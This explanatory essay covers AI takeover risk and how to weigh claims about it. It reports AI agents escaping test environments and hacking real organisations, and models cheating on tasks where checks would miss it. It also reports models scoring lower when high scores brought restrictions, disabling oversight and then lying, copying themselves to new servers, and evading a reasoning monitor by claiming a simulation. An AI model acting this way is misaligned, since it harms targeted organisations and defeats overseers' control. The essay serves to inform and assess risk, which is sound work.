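Anthropic is also judging its own product. It published unflattering details, which makes the account more credible, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. But its first search missed some relevant records, so an incident from January came to light only in August. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

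People worried about takeover can point out that the models attacked real organisations for hours, and that Anthropic's checks before release had not warned of anything so severe. But security specialists interviewed for Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) thought such breakouts were nothing new, and were surprised that AI companies had lacked the controls to notice them at the time. The models were also doing roughly what people had asked, which was to hack something. The incidents are good evidence that models respect boundaries poorly when a task is hard, but very weak evidence that they want power.

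The same behaviour can look negligible or almost universal depending on which runs are counted. Anthropic first found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. When it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The low figure presumably includes many runs in which the model had no reason to look beyond its test. The high figure comes from a task with no legitimate solution, run by an automated tester that was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure shows how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

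Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about a third of the simulated runs. Part of the improvement may have come from training. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic tried exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task. It left them out of the final version, which employees found much more usable, but now considers the omission a mistake. A sceptic can conclude that developers know how to reduce the problem, though a worried reader can reply that Anthropic had a partial remedy and released the more convenient model.

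### Cheating on assigned tasks

Models also cheat on tasks, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

Anthropic found a related behaviour when it searched the training records of five models. In roughly 2–4% of training exercises, a model identified a rule, produced a justification for breaking it, and then broke it. Mythos 5's most common justification, in 42% of the flagged cases, was that the tests would not check for the violation. The rate of this behaviour did not rise during training, which suggests that the exercises were not directly teaching it.

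Sceptics can reply that cheating on a task is very different from seizing power, because an agent that games its score is still trying to do well by a standard that people set.

Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, in which models could find notes from other agents explaining the attack. Eight of its ordinary models never carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The result supports the worry that habits of minor cheating, learned from badly designed training exercises, can turn into serious misbehaviour. It also shows that a bad example from other agents is not always enough to cause such misbehaviour.

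### What people let agents do

Bengio and colleagues describe the setting an AI works in by three features. Criticality is the importance of the systems it works with, such as a power grid. Access covers the channels it can use to affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the actions people authorise it to take, such as making payments. An agent that can rent servers has many more opportunities to escape human control than a customer service chatbot does.

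The available figures on use reveal little about how much people delegate to AI agents. By mid-2025, 46% of American workers used general-purpose AI, but that figure does not show how many let an agent act on their behalf. AISI has analysed 177,000 tools built for AI agents to find out what tasks the agents perform, but even a complete list of tools would not show how often people let agents use them unsupervised.

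Some products give agents considerable freedom. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a second AI program screens the agent's proposed actions, and the user has to step in only if the second program blocks three in a row. Anthropic checked how this screening would have handled three of its incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Stricter filters on Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three incidents.

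Another safeguard, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

People control the setting more directly than they control the other two conditions, and sceptics find that reassuring. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Clearer information also helps with some models. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

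But developers may have less control over a model than their rules suggest. Anthropic wrote in its instructions that there was no internet access, but there was, and nobody noticed for months. Competition also gives companies a reason to grant models wider access and permissions as they improve, so the three conditions are not independent. And developers can't keep safeguards on a model that anyone can download and modify. AISI found that the best downloadable models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though it warned that downloadable models might not match the latest jumps in ability so quickly.

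### Why tests can mislead in both directions

A test can understate what a model can do. AISI has shown that measured ability changes when testers let agents use more computing power, so limiting that power can make a model look weaker than it is. Bengio and colleagues describe some experiments in which models scored lower than usual when told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. A test can also exaggerate the danger by removing obstacles. In its test, AISI switched off the models' safeguards and left the network without defenders.

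Models' awareness of being tested can distort results in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, making it look safer than it is. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the effect seems to have been the reverse. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had first written that at least part of the situation was fake. Since the situation was fake, the models may have behaved worse than they would outside a test. But Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation, so one can't simply dismiss the result.

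Different tests of one model can also give different impressions. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as excelling at respecting the boundaries of its tasks. But AISI found that in simulations the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both statements could be true, because a model can improve in most situations and get worse in one.

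A clean record is easy to overvalue for the same reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. If a model completes 1,000 independent tests without a violation, a tester can be 95% confident that the true violation rate in such tests is below about 0.3%. That still allows up to about 3,000 violations in a million uses, and the calculation doesn't cover situations that the tests left out. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

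### The steps that nobody has observed

Several steps lie between these findings and an AI takeover, and nobody has observed any of them outside a laboratory:

- An AI system develops a lasting aim of its own and pursues it against people's wishes.
- It hides that aim for months from people who are looking for it.
- It obtains money and computing power, copies itself to machines that its developer does not control, and keeps the copies running.
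- It defeats a determined effort by companies and governments to shut it down.
- It turns control of computers into control of institutions, including the people who carry out orders.

Laboratory studies have produced partial examples of some of these behaviours. Bengio and colleagues describe a model that, given the chance, copied what it had been told were its own code and data to new servers. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But the researchers had set up the opportunity in both cases, and in the second their instructions encouraged the behaviour. In February, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Hacking ability has improved a great deal since then, so that finding may already be out of date.

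The last step has the least evidence. Taking over a company's network does not give an AI system command of an army, and none of the hacking tests measures whether soldiers, officials or voters would obey it. Someone who expects takeover can answer that force might be unnecessary if people had already put AI in charge of critical systems. That route would depend much more on what people choose to delegate than on the abilities AISI's practice networks can measure.

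The lack of observations is also less reassuring for some steps than for others. A fight between governments and a self-copying AI system would be hard to miss, so if there is no record of one, it has almost certainly not happened. But an aim that a system had successfully hidden would also be missing from the record. Clumsy attempts to hide an aim should come first and leave traces, but investigators have to look in the right place to find them. Anthropic's search of 481 million records began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed deception that didn't involve internet access.

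## How should a reader test a claim that AI is, or is not, a threat?

Many public claims about AI takeover contain a narrower claim that is easier to defend. Eight checks can help a reader find it. They show how much support a speaker has given for a claim, whether it is a warning or a reassurance. They don't produce a probability, and a claim that fails several of them may still be true.

1. Write out the outcome, the time limit and the conditions. If the speaker left one out, note the gap instead of guessing.
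2. Find out whom the organisers asked and how many declined. If one person is speaking alone, consider who stayed silent.
3. Separate evidence from opinion. A test that others can repeat is evidence about AI, while a probability is mainly evidence of what somebody believes.
4. Find out how the organisers combined the answers. A mean, a median and a negotiated sentence can make the same group sound very different.
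5. Look at the spread as well as the midpoint.
6. Check the speaker's record and interests. A conflict of interest is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, not to reject the claim.
7. Compare the date of the evidence, which may be much older than the publication, with AI progress since then.
8. Ask what observation would prove the claim wrong.

The outcome comes first because the other checks depend on it. For example, a hacking test can be strong evidence about the risk of cyberattacks but much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. The last check is hard to pass, even for claims that look precise. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". This prediction has a date, but if no takeover has happened by September 2027, he can still say that the agents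 were capable of one.

### The reassurance of February 2026

Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". The outcome in this claim is fairly clear, because they also define loss of control. The claim gives no time frame except that it is about current systems. It needs no conditions because it is about ability, and a system that can't escape control won't do so, whatever its goals and however carelessly people use it.

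The contributors held very different views. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of doom at 10–20%, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks such figures are too unreliable to guide policy. The list of contributors doesn't show who declined to take part.

The claim rests partly on tests, such as those in which agents lost track of long tasks. But it is also a judgement, because experts don't agree on which abilities an AI system would need, or at what level. Bengio and colleagues could still conclude that existing systems fell short, without knowing the exact threshold, if the systems were far below any plausible one.

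The team combined opinions by drafting and review, so the chapter gives no median or range and describes the disagreement in words. Some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others find any such catastrophe implausible. The experts disagree mostly about future systems, so they could still broadly agree about the systems of 2025.

Earlier panels' reassurances about the present have mostly been accurate, which is some reason to trust this one. Some of the reviewers came from AI companies, which would presumably welcome good news. But Bengio, who had final responsibility, has repeatedly warned of catastrophic harm from AI, so a reassuring finding from him is more credible than the same finding from a company that sells AI.

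The main weakness is that the team used evidence published before December 2025, so by December 2026 the "current" systems were at least a year old. Newer models have since broken into real organisations' computers and taken over a hardened practice network. Published evidence may also have missed models that companies had built but not released.

The finding that AI systems could not have escaped human control for good covers only those publicly documented in late 2025. Anyone who applies it to today's models needs newer evidence. An AI that copied itself to outside computers and kept running despite a determined effort to delete it would clearly refute the same claim about today's models, but nobody has reported one.

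### A safety researcher's 10%

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reported. The outcome is extinction and the time limit is September 2036, but he gave no conditions, so it is unclear whether the figure allows for governments stepping in to slow development. The headline of Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) left out the time limit.

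Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation when he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The "we" suggests that his colleagues agree, but the post doesn't show how many do, or whether they would also say 10%. Nobody surveyed a sample of them, and those who disagreed had less reason to post.

Hubinger's estimate is an opinion. His stated reason was that AI might improve itself until it became superintelligent, and that this process was moving faster than Anthropic had expected. Other people can partly check that reason, and METR's later estimate of Anthropic's pace supports it. But his reason explains only why superintelligence might arrive soon. According to the BBC report that Slashdot reproduced, he did not explain how AI systems would wipe people out.

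Even a single speaker's estimate can cover a wide range. Hubinger's "more than 10%" has no upper limit, so it could mean 11% or 60%. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If Hubinger meant it that way, the figure is too rough for precise calculations. His estimate is also well above the typical expert's. In the LEAP survey of spring 2026, the median expert gave a 5% chance, assuming rapid progress, that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave a higher probability to a worse outcome, over a period less than half as long.

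He offered no record of past forecasts with the estimate. His employer was weeks away from going public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and some people took his post for fear marketing, while others thought it was a communications blunder. These can't easily both be true, and neither changes the evidence. It is more useful to consider his job, which gives him direct knowledge of the safety research at one leading company. But someone in that job is also more likely than most people to have been worried from the start.

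The estimate predates November's forecasts of much faster AI progress. Since Hubinger was worried about exactly that, he might now give a higher figure.

We may never know whether he was right, because humanity's survival to 2036 would be only weak evidence against a 10% estimate. His reasons are easier to test. If AI stops speeding up its own development, or if researchers find a reliable way to align superintelligence, he should lower his estimate, and a good interviewer would ask him by how much.

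Two parts of Hubinger's statement are better supported than his 10% estimate. He considered the risk from present models low, which agrees with the February finding. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Like outsiders, he can only guess at the chance of extinction, but he is extremely well placed to know whether his own company has a plan.

### The president's "hoax"

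On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump described "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" as a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Taken literally, this claim covers every harm from AI, and it is false because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes a more specific version from the same day, in which the hoax includes robots "marching into our Cities". Researchers who warn of AI takeover usually describe software that evades control, so debunking a robot invasion would not refute most of their argument.

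Trump's claim has no time limit or probability, but it depends on who is president. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which he said the country had. By that reasoning, the reassurance no longer holds when such a president leaves office. He also credited his administration with stopping Anthropic from doing bad, or potentially bad, things, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the dangers are all a hoax.

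Calling a warning a hoax accuses the people who give it of dishonesty, not just of being mistaken. Trump therefore needed evidence of deceit, but his main argument was to ask when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would really do that, asking for them is a sign of sincerity, though the leaders might expect the rules to hurt their rivals more, or never to pass. Even if the leaders are sincere, they could be wrong about the danger.

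Trump also argued that restrictions would help China overtake the United States. That may be a good reason to oppose restrictions, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

Trump was giving his own opinion, so there was no sample, average or range. Industry leaders were divided. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him that there was too much alarm, while Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk wanted more government oversight. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, and Trump faced midterm elections in which AI had become a political liability. A president can see classified information, which could make his judgement more valuable, but Trump cited none. He has also called climate change a hoax despite the scientific evidence, so his use of the word is not a reliable guide.

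Trump's tone changed about two weeks later, when he said that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord that would include internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In November he told CBS that the risks could be managed and that "I don't mind guardrails" (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He may have had dangers other than takeover in mind, so he did not necessarily contradict himself. But a reader who quotes the September posts as his settled position would be out of date.

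He named no observation that would change his mind. Private messages showing that the people issuing warnings didn't believe them would support the accusation, and an anonymous survey of AI company staff could count against it. Coxon's decision to give up his job already counts against it. The claims that hold up are that no AI has taken over, that some warnings may serve commercial interests, and that restrictions could have strategic drawbacks. All three could be true whether the risk is high or low. A post that only announced "AI will destroy us all" would fail the same checks.

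### When is an uncertain estimate worth acting on?

A government may have to act before anyone can show which estimate is right. Saeri and colleagues cite an international standard for risk management, ISO 31000, which advises putting effort into risks in proportion to their expected harm, meaning likelihood multiplied by impact. By that rule, the most that a safety measure is worth is

maximum worthwhile cost = *p* × *r* × *L*

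where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *r* is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens.

The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with a median probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned participants with 20%. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk is therefore worth up to 0.012% of the loss to a typical sceptic and up to 2% to a typical concerned participant. If, for illustration, both value the loss at ten years of world output, or roughly $1,200 trillion, the sceptic should be willing to spend up to about $140 billion and the concerned participant up to $24 trillion.

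Both should then support a $50 billion programme of testing and security that removed a tenth of the risk. They would disagree about a slowdown that cut the risk by the same amount for $1 trillion, and both should reject a measure costing $30 trillion. So people can agree on cheap measures even when their estimates differ by a factor of more than 150.

In practice, they also disagree about *r*. Many concerned people doubt that ordinary regulation would restrain a superintelligent system. If one of them puts the risk at 20% but thinks a testing law would remove only a thousandth of it, the law is worth 0.02% of the loss to her. That is not much more than the sceptic would gain from a measure that removes a tenth of the risk. She may support the law less strongly than her 20% estimate would suggest.

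An official who doesn't know whom to believe should not simply adopt the lower estimate. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the concerned group's figure is right and a 95% chance that the sceptics' is. Her own estimate is

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.12% ≈ 1.1%

or about nine times the sceptics' figure. This is a strong argument for taking a minority view seriously, but like any average, it gives a great deal of influence to whoever names the highest number. She therefore needs to decide how much trust each group has earned before she sees how alarming its figure is.

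The calculation has other gaps. It ignores any danger that the measure itself creates. It treats a sure cost as equivalent to an uncertain loss with the same expected value, although most people willingly pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. It also depends on *L*, which some philosophers would set far higher to include everyone who might have lived in the future.

### How much risk do other industries accept?

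Engineers in other industries have worked on a similar problem for decades. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the question "How safe is safe enough?" to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power.

Some industries now set numerical limits on acceptable risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, the usual British rule is to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

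The table converts four estimates of AI risk into yearly figures, assuming that the danger is the same every year.

| Estimate or limit | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Hubinger: at least 10% for extinction within ten years | At least 1 in 95 |
| Concerned group in 2023: 20% for existential catastrophe by 2100 | About 1 in 350 |
| British nuclear limit: unacceptable above this | 1 in 10,000 |
| Superforecasters in 2022: 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 | About 1 in 20,000 |
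| Sceptics in 2023: 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100 | About 1 in 64,000 |
| British nuclear limit: broadly acceptable below this | 1 in a million |

Even the sceptics' figure is too high to count as broadly acceptable by the standards for British nuclear plants. The operators of a plant that risky would have to keep looking for affordable ways to make it safer, and they would have to shut it down if the risk were as high as Hubinger's figure.

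But the comparison is rough. The nuclear limits cover the risk to an individual, so they are a poor guide to disasters that kill many people at once. Suppose AI had a 10% chance of killing a million people within five years. This would add only about 1 in 400,000 a year to the average person's risk of death, well within the range that can be tolerable under British rules, but few governments would ignore it. The AI figures are also based on much less data than reactor estimates are. And AI might bring much larger benefits than a power station, which could justify accepting more risk.

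*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to AI among the industries it examines. Critics of nuclear comparisons have objected that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, involve centralised control and clear physical constraints. *Catastrophic Liability* answers that it compares AI with civilian nuclear power. That addresses only part of the objection, because a power station also stays in one place, whereas anyone with an AI model's files can copy it.

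Readers have no single method to borrow from other fields. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), American regulators of medical devices consider how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely the malfunction is to hurt a patient, and how many patients are exposed. For an AI takeover, nobody can measure how likely a malfunction is to cause harm.

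AI developers mostly avoid setting a maximum risk. Instead, they use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, or marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises companies for measuring marginal risk against different baselines. If each company compares its new model with a rival's latest one, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit risk tolerance in one developer's safety framework and scored it 8% on that point. It recommended that the developer state the most risk it would accept, preferably as a probability and a severity.

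Readers should also check where a supposed risk limit comes from. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reported that many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But in the Delphi study it described, Saeri and colleagues called 10% a "descriptive reference level" for comparing risks, "not an objective threshold".

### Precaution and its critics

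The case for precaution doesn't require a high estimate of the risk. *the basic argument for ai safety* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent investigation and investment in precautions. This is a modest demand because research costs little compared with the possible loss, and people can stop funding it if the danger fades, but they can't undo extinction.

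A reader replied that there was little or no evidence that such technology was near, because language models lacked some of the abilities it would need, such as learning and planning. AI agents have since improved at long tasks, which weakens the example, but the reader was right to focus on how much evidence should support the 1%. If a bare assertion were enough, anyone could demand money by naming a catastrophe. Critics of the Large Hadron Collider could have stopped it by asserting a 1% risk, however good the physicists' arguments were.

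When the probability is tiny and the stakes are almost unlimited, as in Pascal's wager, any expense can look worthwhile. It is sensible to refuse to act on calculations like that, but this doesn't justify dismissing a risk of 0.12%. That is about 1 in 830, well within the range of risks that people routinely insure against. The better objection to estimates of AI risk is that nobody can verify them, which applies as much to 0.12% as to 20%.

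Precaution can also support opposite policies. A long pause might delay medical treatments that would save many lives, or allow a less careful country to take the lead. Trump's argument against regulation, that it could leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, is also precautionary. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* objects that AI's promoters have used the logic of an arms race to lower safety standards without settling how much risk is acceptable. Supporters of a pause and supporters of a race should both have to say how likely the outcome they fear is and how much their policy would reduce that risk.

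Researchers have described how an AI takeover might happen, and tests have shown early versions of some of the necessary abilities, though nobody has seen the later steps. That seems enough to justify research, better tests and preparation. A costly and lasting halt to AI development needs a stronger case, because its value depends much more on which estimate of the risk is right.

### Measures that help whichever side is right

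Governments can also look for measures whose value depends less on the probability. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. The UK's current assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. It would therefore leave out a takeover expected in the 2030s, even though the sceptics' average of 1 in 64,000 is above the probability threshold.

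Their alternative starts with the response. For example, officials can ask who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented computers, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers that agency would need to have the computers shut down. They can answer these questions without agreeing on how likely the event is.

Mengesha and colleagues applied this method to four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose scenarios that differed as much as possible, rated the abilities governments might need in each scenario, and ranked those abilities under several rules. One, the "no-regret" rule, favours abilities that help in many scenarios without doing much harm. Another, the "worst-case" rule, counts only abilities that are indispensable in the most severe scenarios.

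Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before deciding how cautious it wants to be. But the team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and described the findings as illustrative. The ranking also changed under a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis on their own. Under that rule, mobilising institutions helped in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use helped in 32%.

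Another early result is that 12 of the 13 abilities were indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios, so a government that had prepared 11 of them might still fail. Taking only the easy measures may be a good start but still remove far less than a tenth of the risk.

Better security is probably the clearest example of a measure both sides can support. Anthropic says that properly isolating test environments would have prevented its models' break-ins, and isolation makes sense whether the danger is a hostile AI, a reckless one or a human thief. External reviews of AI models can also appeal to both sides, and even a president who had called the danger a hoax could sign an accord that included them. Someone who takes the 20% estimate seriously will want much more than this, while someone who believes the 0.12% estimate may not, so whether expensive measures are justified still depends on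 the evidence about AI itself.
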